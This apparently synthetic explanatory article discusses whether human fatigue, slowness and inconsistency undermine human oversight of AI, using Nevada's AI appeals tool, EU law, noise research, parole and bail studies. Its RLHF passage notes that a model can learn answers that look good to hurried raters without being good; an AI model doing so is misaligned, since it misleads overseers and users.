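# Human cognitive limits and the value of human oversight of AI decisions

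## What human oversight of AI is, and which human limits are in dispute

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system and has the power to correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers treat it as a safeguard in fields such as medicine, hiring and public benefits, where a wrong decision can do serious harm. The people who do this work get tired, take far longer than the machine, and sometimes decide the same case differently. Researchers and officials disagree about whether those traits undermine the safeguard.

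Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals is an example of human oversight of AI. When someone appeals a decision on benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling within 30 days. In March 2026 the state's employment department was about to give part of that job to an AI tool run by Google. The tool reads the hearing documents, checks the relevant Nevada law and produces a ruling, which the referee must sign off on (The Nevada Independent, *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). Officials said the tool could do this in five minutes. Without it, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. The referee's check of the tool's work can add 10 to 30 minutes.

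The contract with Google requires a success rate of 90 percent, and state workers decide what counts as a success. At that minimum, about five of every fifty rulings a referee receives would be wrong. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said these faults had been fixed. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers could trust the tool too much. Skip Daly, a state senator, had the same worry: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

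In an award submission, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR stressed that referees keep full authority over every decision. It also listed faster and more consistent rulings among the benefits, but gave no figures for consistency. The promise of consistency is awkward because, if the tool makes rulings more consistent, referees were less consistent working alone, and those same referees now have the final say over the tool.

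### Where people oversee AI

The Nevada referee approves each decision before it takes effect, an arrangement engineers often call "human in the loop". A reviewer is a person who approves or changes individual decisions, and overrides the machine's decision by replacing it with another. "Overseer" is a broader term for anyone who monitors an AI system and has the power to intervene.

Some overseers watch a system that acts by itself and step in only when something goes wrong. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a person who sees that a factory robot is milliseconds away from injuring a worker and presses the stop button. If this person does nothing, the robot carries on, whereas no ruling goes out until the Nevada referee acts.

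Other overseers set the system's goals, examine its results in bulk, and have it changed or withdrawn if the results are bad, without handling individual decisions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call part of this work systemic oversight, as when a developer follows a system over many tasks, notices that its performance is drifting and retrains it. They add compliance oversight, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining because of patient reports. Sterz and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which monitoring a system's performance is not in itself oversight. The broader definition makes sense where the auditor can order a correction, because the auditor then has real power over the system.

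How much human slowness matters depends on the job. Ten minutes of hesitation does little harm to a benefit claimant and hardly affects an auditor who works through weeks of data, but it makes the person at the stop button useless. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), because the overseer can still act before the output takes effect. Time pressure is also greatest in this kind of oversight.

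Gaube and colleagues distinguish three expectations of the overseer, in rising order of difficulty. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires the person to recognise when the system is behaving inadequately and decide whether to override it. In what they call synergy, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone. An overseer who manages the handover well may still be poor at the other two.

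Human judgement also enters before anyone uses the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, treat this as part of oversight and warn that raters who work under time pressure make errors that training builds into the system. A model can learn to produce answers that look good to a hurried reader without being good. Raters cannot stop the system and usually don't see the consequences of their choices. A mistake that many raters share can affect everyone who later uses the model, not just one claimant, as a referee's mistake does.

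### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal duty of this kind. It covers "high-risk" systems, a category that takes in safety-critical products (listed in Annex I) and uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings (Annex III). The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

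- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

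For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that appears in the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found little in the legislative history to explain why, and believe that no earlier EU provision explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They also see a mismatch in who bears the duty, because the provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises in the workplace of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Enforcement will be difficult because for many decisions nobody can establish the right answer, so the overseer's error can't be measured. Fatigue,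 mood and disagreement between overseers do not appear in Article 14. The double check for biometric matches comes closest to addressing them, since it prevents one person's lapse from determining the outcome.

None of these duties applies yet. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, according to the privacy think tank FPF (2026). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved it to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for the products under Annex I. A system already in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A European benefits office with an older, unchanged high-risk tool could therefore wait until then to comply.

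Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions, including contractual necessity and explicit consent. Under those two exceptions, the person affected can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

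The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. Member states' governments removed that change from their first compromise draft, as the digital rights network EDRi noted in *The Digital Omnibus*. In October 2026 the governments agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore remains unchanged for now.

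Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a human signature can turn an automated decision into a human one on paper. The EDPS objects that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated.

### Which human limits are in dispute

Critics of human judgement point to several failings, which need different remedies. Bias is error in the same direction across many judgements. Nevada's referees would show bias if they all gave too little weight to what claimants say. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, between people or in one person over time. An example would be two referees ruling differently on the same file. Occasion noise is noise caused by passing conditions such as mood, fatigue or the time of day.

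Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when one would accept the same advice from a person, or when it is better than one's own judgement. Automation bias leads people to override machines too rarely and algorithm aversion leads them to do so too often, so warning people against one can make the other worse.

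Which of these failings matter depends on what makes a good overseer. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | How an overseer can lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to make a relevant change to the system or its effects | The stop button does not work, or the organisation ignores objections by default |
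| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the action that would reduce it | A physician with little experience of a disease does not recognise a wrong diagnosis |
| Self-control | The ability to choose a course of action and carry it through | A dull shift watching autonomous vehicles makes the mind wander |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risk, with due regard for other interests | A manager who checks a hiring tool for fairness also has orders to invite only the top candidates |

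Some of these failures were not caused by human limits. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in the United Kingdom. Faster or steadier advisers would have made no difference, because Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, as the EDPS recounts.

Slowness threatens causal power and epistemic access. Of the sixteen helpful and harmful factors that Sterz and colleagues list, only time pressure weakens causal power. If the chance to override lasts a split second, the overseer may not reach the button. An overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning may also fail to understand it. But whether someone is too slow depends on the time allowed. The same referee could be given half an hour per file or half a minute, and only the shorter limit puts these two conditions at risk.

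The same overview lists exhaustion and automation bias as threats to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Its examples of lost self-control are mostly drastic, such as severe sleep deprivation, intoxication or a seizure, so an ordinary bad mood would hardly count. More plausibly, a bad mood affects which facts an overseer notices and how much trouble they are willing to take, and so somewhat weakens their epistemic access and intentions. This fits the overview well enough, since it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree and requires only that an overseer be effective enough for the setting.

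Noise is harder to fit into the four conditions, because they apply to one overseer in one situation. Two referees could each satisfy all four and still rule differently on the same appeal. Sometimes the disagreement will show that one referee lacks knowledge. In other cases the law allows either ruling, and neither referee has failed at oversight, even though the claimant's result depends on which of them took the case.

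### Three claims about those limits

Some critics claim that human limits undermine oversight. Sterz and colleagues report that critics see an irony in appointing human experts to supervise AI systems that were often built to outperform them. Ben Green has raised this objection to policies that require oversight. Crootof and colleagues, whom the EDPS quotes, fear that pairing a human with a machine can produce the worst of both, with human slowness delaying the machine and human bias making it less consistent. Because this claim is about results, testing it requires comparing decisions made with and without an overseer.

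A contrary claim is that the limits are a main reason to value oversight. A slow reviewer delays harm as well as benefit, which leaves time for somebody to object. Referees whose judgments vary will not all make the same mistake, whereas a tool that has the wrong statute can repeat the error in every appeal the statute applies to. The capacity for feeling that makes a referee moody may also help the referee appreciate a claimant's circumstances.

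Evidence that people catch errors is not enough to show that their cognitive limits improve oversight. Advocates of oversight often hope that people will weigh ethical considerations or judge unusual cases better than machines do. If they are right, the claim that limits undermine oversight is weaker, but the benefit comes from people's knowledge, not their slowness or mood. A faster and steadier person with the same knowledge might do better still. Defenders of a limit have to show that oversight would be worse without it. They may succeed for one form of oversight and fail for another, since a delay that protects a benefit claimant does not help a worker beside a robot.

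The remaining claim is that oversight is valuable for reasons that do not depend on how accurately people judge. For example, somebody should be answerable for a decision, or a person should be able to put their case to another person. Someone can hold this view and still accept that overseers make decisions somewhat worse.

Even so, responsibility depends on human capacities. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. An overseer who is sometimes wrong can still be accountable for a decision, but that is much harder to say of one who had, for example, only thirty seconds to read the file.

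## How much unaided human decisions vary with the judge, the day and the mood

Critics who say that human limits undermine oversight usually start with unaided decisions. If two judges treat the same defendant differently, or one judge rules differently before and after lunch, they may be no more consistent when they review an AI system's output. Strong evidence shows that decisions depend on who makes them. The evidence that hunger or mood sways them heavily is much weaker, although the hungry judge is the more famous example.

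### How noise adds to error

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known account of the problem in their book *Noise* (2021). They treat judgement as a kind of measurement in which the mind is the instrument. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the account to cancer treatment and set out its two equations. For the total error in a set of judgements, the equation is:

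mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An error is the difference between a judgement and the right answer. Bias is the average error, and noise is how widely the errors scatter around that average. Squaring the errors keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling out.

System noise is the noise across a whole court or organisation. It has two parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

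Level noise comes from differences in overall severity, as when one judge gives longer sentences on average than another. Judges also differ in how they respond to particular cases, which is called pattern noise. For example, a judge who is mild on average may still be harsh towards burglars. In cancer treatment, one doctor may draw larger tumour outlines than a colleague on nearly every scan (level noise), and the two may also respond differently to particular types of tumour (pattern noise).

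Suppose two judges sentence the same two offenders:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Judge B | 8 years | 6 years | 7 years |
| Average for the case | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |

In case 1, each judge is two years from the average of six, so the squared distance is 4. In case 2, the judges agree, so it is 0. System noise² is the mean of 4 and 0, which is 2.

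Judge A's average is one year below the overall average and Judge B's is one year above it, so level noise² is 1. If they differed only in severity, A would give five years in both cases and B would give seven. Each of the four actual sentences is one year away from those figures, so pattern noise² is also 1, and the two add up to 2.

Suppose the right sentence was five years in both cases. The average sentence was six, so the bias is one year. The four errors are −1, 1, 3 and 1, and the mean of their squares is 3, which equals the squared bias (1) plus the squared noise (2). Judge A's lenient sentence in case 1 does not help the offender who gets eight years from Judge B.

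Occasion noise is part of pattern noise. Perhaps Judge A was in an unusually good mood on the day of case 1 and would have given a five-year sentence a week later. The table can't show this, because each judge saw each case only once. To isolate occasion noise, a researcher has to give the same judge the same case again, preferably after the judge has forgotten it. Courts rarely provide such repeats.

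The error equation also contains a value judgement. Squaring the errors makes a sentence two years too long count the same as one two years too short. Many people would not weigh a bail judge's errors equally, since jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one do different kinds of harm. The equation also assumes a right answer, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that nobody can establish one for many of the decisions that people oversee. Noise is easier to measure than bias because it doesn't depend on the right answer. In the example, system noise² is 2 whatever the right sentence is.

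### Noise audits

A noise audit measures this variation inside an organisation. The organisers give the same few realistic written cases to employees who handle such cases every day. Each employee answers alone and anonymously. Managers guess beforehand how much the answers will differ, and the analysts compare that guess with the result.

*Noise* reports an audit of this kind that two of its three authors ran at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for the same five invented customers. The median difference between two underwriters' premiums was about 55 percent of their average, as when one asks for $8,000 and another for $14,000. For claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, it was 43 percent. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that when Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much variation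 they would expect, the median answer was 10 percent.

One insurer's result does not show how noisy other organisations are, and employees who answer alone on paper cannot consult a colleague as they might at work. But the design has a great advantage over court records because every underwriter saw the same information, so facts that only some of them knew cannot explain the differences.

In one study described in the book *Noise*, 208 criminal judges recommended punishments for 16 invented cases and agreed unanimously on prison in only three. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book describes a sentencing study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

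Some studies give the same person the same case more than once. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, cite one in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples at different times. The correlation between their earlier and later assessments was only 0.61, where 1 would mean a perfect match. When software experts estimated the time needed for the same task on different occasions, their estimates varied by 71 percent. These results show that one person's judgement can vary considerably even with the same information, but they do not identify the cause, which could be mood, fatigue or the difficulty of reading a borderline sample. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues write that decisions generally vary even more between people than they do for one person over time.

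### Bail decisions in Houston

Judges may differ more or less in real cases than in invented ones. A 2019 legal settlement requires Harris County in Texas, which includes Houston, to make many of its bail records public. Most people accused of minor offences there go free automatically. In the more serious of these cases, a magistrate hears the prosecutor and the public defender, then chooses between a personal bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money.

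Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed 22,361 of these cases from 2020 to 2025. The 21 magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5 percent of them. The researchers asked whether a simple rule could reproduce each magistrate's decisions, and whether the magistrates shared the same rule.

The researchers used decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has earlier warrants. For each magistrate, a program listed every simple tree that predicted the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. Some magistrates had more than a thousand such trees. A single tree might mispredict a decision by accident, but if all of them do, the decision probably departs from the magistrate's usual practice.

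None of the trees could account for the decision in about 18 percent of cases overall, and the share ranged from 2 to 33 percent depending on the magistrate. The researchers read the hearing records for 100 of these unexplained cases and found a reason outside the data in every one. Some forms contained mistakes, such as ticks for both kinds of bond. Some defendants had a history in another county that the database did not cover. In other cases the magistrate had heard details that the database had no field for. For example, two defendants faced the same class of family assault charge, but one had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle and the other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby. Only the first received a personal bond.

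Someone with only the database might have attributed all 100 decisions to whim. But the check is limited, because a magistrate's written reason may not be the real one, and a reader looking for details missing from the database could probably find some in almost any hearing.

Manchanda and colleagues removed the cases that simple decision trees got wrong, then fitted one tree, with at most five questions in a row, to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 percent of those decisions. Removing the other cases first inflated these figures. Before that step, the best tree's accuracy ranged from about 60 percent for one magistrate to 99 percent for another. Some magistrates seem to follow a simple rule, but the evidence for others is weak.

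The rules also differ from one magistrate to the next. The trees for Judge 16 wrongly predicted about 6 percent of that judge's own cases but did much worse on the cases of Judges 1 and 8. But the trees for Judge 2 worked about as well on Judge 3's cases as on Judge 2's own, with median error rates of 24 to 27 percent. Some of the trees for Judge 6 made few errors on Judge 15's cases, while others were wrong more than half the time.

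The magistrates often differed over young defendants. For people aged 24 or under, the models of Judges 4 and 9 produced opposite results in 94 percent of cases. Age helped predict the decisions of all 21 magistrates, and the number of warrants helped predict those of 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important variables for 12 of the 21, so a magistrate can follow a stable rule and still be unfair.

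Two magistrates never decide the same real case, so the researchers also compared similar ones. They took a case, found a close match decided by the same magistrate and another decided by a different one, and repeated this about a thousand times for each pair of magistrates. The results agreed in 76 percent of matches for the same magistrate but only about 55 percent for different magistrates.

A coin toss is a poor comparison when one answer is much more common than the other, though Manchanda and colleagues call 55 percent agreement close to random guessing. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5 percent of personal bonds without reading the files would agree about 71 percent of the time. Agreement as low as 55 percent suggests that some magistrates refuse far more often than others, or that the matched cases were more evenly split than the full set. The gap between 76 and 55 percent is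 more informative than either number alone, because both come from the same sets of matched cases, and it indicates that a change of magistrate makes a large difference.

The study provides much less evidence about mood. When one magistrate decided two similar cases differently, the cause could have been a bad day or a real difference between the cases that the matching did not capture. The researchers had also already removed the unexplained cases, which may well have included decisions made on a bad day.

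### When variation is not error

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment tools, separates three possible inputs to a judge's prediction. X is the facts on record, such as age and criminal history. U is the relevant facts that the judge can see but that are missing from the database, such as signs of remorse. ε is noise, which includes fatigue and other irrelevant influences. In this notation, the judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε) and the machine's is f(X), where g and f describe how the judge and the machine turn information into predictions.

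A researcher who has only the recorded data (X) cannot tell whether a decision was influenced by facts missing from the data (U) or by noise (ε). The two assault cases in Houston looked identical in the database, and the magistrate's reason for treating them differently appeared only in the hearing records. Counting how often a reviewer overrides an AI system has the same problem, because an override based on a fact the system never received looks the same in the log as one made in a bad temper.

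But unrecorded facts cannot explain every difference between judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation between judges even though the courts assigned cases at random. Random assignment gives every judge roughly the same mix of cases over time, including unrecorded facts. If one judge still grants asylum far more often than another, the difference must come largely from the judges themselves.

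Even then, neither judge has necessarily made a mistake. Detaining more defendants generally prevents some crimes but also locks up more people who would have committed none. Strict and lenient judges may agree about the risks but disagree about which is worse, releasing someone who commits a crime or detaining someone who would not have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accept that such differences can be a matter of values, but add that ideology can also distort how judges read evidence and precedent, so a difference in values may come with errors of judgement.

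Only *unwanted* variation counts as noise, so someone must decide which variation is unwanted. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues consider variation indispensable in some settings because it reflects people's different knowledge, experience and moral views. An insurance company has little reason to want its premiums to depend on who sets them. Courts and benefits offices are harder to classify, because a claimant has good reason to object to a result that depends on who decides the case, even where the law allows either ruling.

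### Hunger, fatigue and mood

In a 2016 Harvard Business Review article, Kahneman and his colleagues wrote that mood, the time since the last meal and the weather strongly influence people's judgements. *Noise*, a later book he co-wrote, is more cautious. According to Econlib, he and his co-authors think pattern noise is the largest source of noise in many systems, and they attribute most of it to stable differences in how people respond to particular cases. They tentatively think occasion noise, the variation caused by passing influences such as mood, is often only a small share of the total.

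The most famous evidence for a large effect comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on 50 days. The judges sat on two parole boards that handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. A judge typically decided about 23 cases a day, spent six minutes on each, and took a snack break and a lunch break.

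At the start of the day, judges ruled for the prisoner about 65 percent of the time. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and jumped back to about 65 percent after the break. The same happened in the next session. All eight judges were more favourable at the start of a session than at the end. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms and whether a rehabilitation programme was available.

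Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, and that tired judges choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings did take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written decisions were almost twice as long. Nearly half of the "rejections" were postponements, which also fits this explanation. But the researchers acknowledged that they had not measured mood or mental fatigue, and they could not separate the effect of food from that of rest.

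Their conclusion holds only if the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) disputed this in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, after examining the original data and 227 other decisions and interviewing people involved in the hearings. They reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Such prisoners are less likely to get parole, so the approval rate would fall even if the judge never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they accounted for legal representation.

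Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that planning alone could produce the same curve. He simulated a judge who makes no errors, never tires and receives cases in random order. The judge has a rough time limit for each session and leaves the next case until after the break if it looks too long to finish. Favourable rulings take longer, so the cases that still fit near the end of a session mostly get unfavourable rulings.

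Glöckner calculated that with five minutes left, the judge could fit in 46 percent of the unfavourable cases but only 12 percent of the favourable ones. Since about 36 percent of all cases were favourable, only about 13 percent of the cases short enough to start would be favourable. The long case that the judge put off then opens the next session, which helps to explain the jump in favourable rulings after the break. Sessions with many cases also tend to include many quick refusals, so the last points on the curve come from unusual sessions.

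The simulated judge has to guess how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file or the presence of a lawyer. According to Danziger and colleagues, the real judges learned nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared. Glöckner found that a decline could arise even without such guesses if each ruling slightly resembled the one before it and the analysis left out the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as the original had. His simulations show that the curve is weak evidence that hunger affected the rulings, though they do not prove that the real judges planned their sessions around such guesses.

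The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Researchers often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and conventionally call 0.8 large. Glöckner put the fall in parole approvals at 1.96. When 23 laboratories tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found a *d* of 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero. A day of parole hearings may be more tiring than a laboratory task, as Glöckner allows. Still, *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, in Nautilus, argues that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect as large as the one in the parole data. If that is right, something other than fatigue must have contributed to the fall in approvals, though fatigue could still explain part of it.

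A follow-up by Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, found a smaller effect in newly collected data on 804 parole rulings from the same setting, made in 2005, 2006 and 2008. Approvals fell from about 60 percent at the start of a session to around 30 percent, rather than to nearly zero as in the original study. After adjustment for differences between cases and judges, each later place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, so ten places would lower it by about 14 points.

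Meier and colleagues suggest that the original drop may have been steeper partly because the earlier team had excluded the last 5 percent of cases, which Glöckner had criticised. They tested several of his predictions and found little sign that planning was the main cause of the decline. Of the 12 characteristics they checked, only legal representation was clearly related to a prisoner's place in the queue, and the decline did not depend on it. Officials also told them that the prison service had set the order at random, which contradicts what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had heard. These are serious answers to the critics, but two of the four researchers had also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

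Even a real effect of case order need not come from mood. Meier and colleagues mention a 2019 study of asylum judges that found the opposite pattern, with applicants less likely to succeed if the judge heard them earlier in the day. If fatigue always made judges harsher, the later applicants should have done worse, although these judges had less time to tire because they decided at most five cases a day. The pattern may arise because judges compare each case with the one before it.

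Naci Mocan and Ozkan Eren tested the effect of mood more directly in a 2018 study of juvenile sentencing in Louisiana. Meier and colleagues report that judges in the study ruled more harshly after their team, a prominent college football team, unexpectedly lost. The result of a football game has no obvious connection with which cases come up or in what order, so this design avoids the main objections to the parole study. It still relies on the assumption that the defeat changed the judges' mood. Such defeats are also infrequent, so they could account for only a small part of the variation in sentences over a year, even if each one had a marked effect.

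The hungry-judge parole study has nevertheless become a stock argument for automation. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, found that writers on AI in law use it to answer worries about biased software, and argued that the effect itself is doubtful. The differences among underwriters, among magistrates and among asylum judges are better evidence for the claim that human overseers are unreliable. They also call for other remedies, because giving a benefits office's referees more breaks would not help a claimant whose case depends on which of two well-rested referees hears it.

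## How people compare with formulas and AI systems on the same cases

Noise makes people's judgments less accurate, but a machine will not necessarily do better. To test whether it does, researchers give people and a machine the same cases and compare their judgments with the actual outcomes. Psychologists have made such comparisons with simple formulas since the first half of the twentieth century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well as the people.

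### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate as a comparison of two methods in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert reads the information about a person and weighs it mentally. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the information, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared the methods on outcomes such as whether people succeeded in training or returned to crime. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the experts or better.

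*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) compared experts with formulas across 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas kept their advantage even over more experienced experts. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview.

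### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

A formula might win because it weighs the evidence better than people do. Lewis Goldberg, another psychologist, found a stranger result in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality test scores of 861 patients and rated each patient as more likely psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings and ignored the patients' real diagnoses:

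rating = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + e

The x's are the test scores, the b's are the weights that the psychologist seems to give them, and e is whatever the weights do not explain. Goldberg then dropped e and used the rest to make predictions. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses. The models of the psychologists reached 0.31, although they used only information about the patients that the psychologists had also used.

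The gain comes from losing e. If e is pure noise, unrelated to the diagnosis, the correlations follow a simple rule:

r(expert, outcome) = r(expert, model) × r(model, outcome)

Suppose a model of an expert's ratings makes predictions that correlate 0.5 with the outcome and 0.8 with the ratings. If the rest of the variation in the ratings is noise, the ratings correlate only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the outcome. An expert who applied their own weights perfectly would match the model, and lapses reduce accuracy. In practice, the part of the ratings that the model leaves out also contains some real insight, such as noticing that two test scores mean something different in combination. For Goldberg's psychologists, removing the noise improved accuracy slightly more than losing the insight reduced it.

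Robyn Dawes further weakened the case for the expert's weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He reported results for formulas whose weights were random except for their direction, so that a worrying score always counted as worrying. On Goldberg's patients, these formulas averaged 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists, and weighting every score equally gave 0.34. Most of the benefit came from applying some sensible rule consistently. But a person still had to choose what to measure and which way it should count, and Dawes thought people were much better at this than at combining the results.

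This is good evidence that inconsistency makes human judgement worse. It doesn't show that an inconsistent person is useless as a reviewer, because the models' only input was the test scores.

### The broken leg

Meehl gave the classic reason for letting people overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula, because the broken leg settles the matter. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it.

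The example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly prevents a trip to the cinema. Most reasons for an override are weaker. A claimant who seems evasive at a hearing may be lying or just nervous, and a referee who overrides the formula because of it will often be wrong. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl made this point in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). In the studies they reviewed, clinicians who could see the formula's answer and override it did so too often, and would have done better by always following it.

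The broken-leg example justifies letting people override the machine, but only when they know facts it lacks. How often such facts turn up depends on the work. The Houston magistrates regularly heard details of an assault that the court database had no field for. A reviewer who reads the same file as the machine has far fewer chances to learn such facts.

### Bail decisions in New York

The best-known modern comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to return to court or be arrested again. The algorithm built many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The team then simulated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

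Such a simulation runs into what researchers call the selective labels problem. Outcomes exist only for defendants whom a judge released, so nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. A simple workaround is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made this kind of assumption in a 2024 study of sentencing in Virginia, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. But a judge may have jailed someone because of a warning sign missing from the record, in which case the assumption makes the jailed group look safer than it was.

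Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem by using the differences between judges. The courts assigned cases to judges in effect at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. An invented example shows how this helps:

1. A lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80.
2. Of the strict judge's 80, 16 miss court or are arrested again.
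3. The algorithm takes the lenient judge's 90 and jails the 10 it ranks as riskiest, which leaves 80.
4. The lenient judge really did release all of those 80, so their outcomes are on record. If only 12 of them got into trouble, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number.

This works only for defendants whom some judge was willing to release. For those whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about the defendants' risk.

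In the simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Part of the explanation is that the strict judges in New York jailed extra people from all levels of predicted risk. Jailing the riskiest defendants first would have prevented more crime. Judges also relied too much on the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

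Kleinberg's team found Goldberg's result among judges too. A model they trained to imitate the judges' decisions, with no information about later crimes, would have reduced crime more than the judges did, so some of the judges' errors came from applying their own standards inconsistently. The algorithm that predicted misconduct did much better than this model, so the rest of the errors came from the standards themselves.

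Ashesh Rambachan (2024) later studied the same data with fewer assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and he was more cautious about replacing them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm make the decisions where such mistakes occurred improved outcomes. Whether letting it make every decision was an improvement depended on how one weighs unnecessary detention against crimes by people on release.

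### What laboratory and court comparisons leave out

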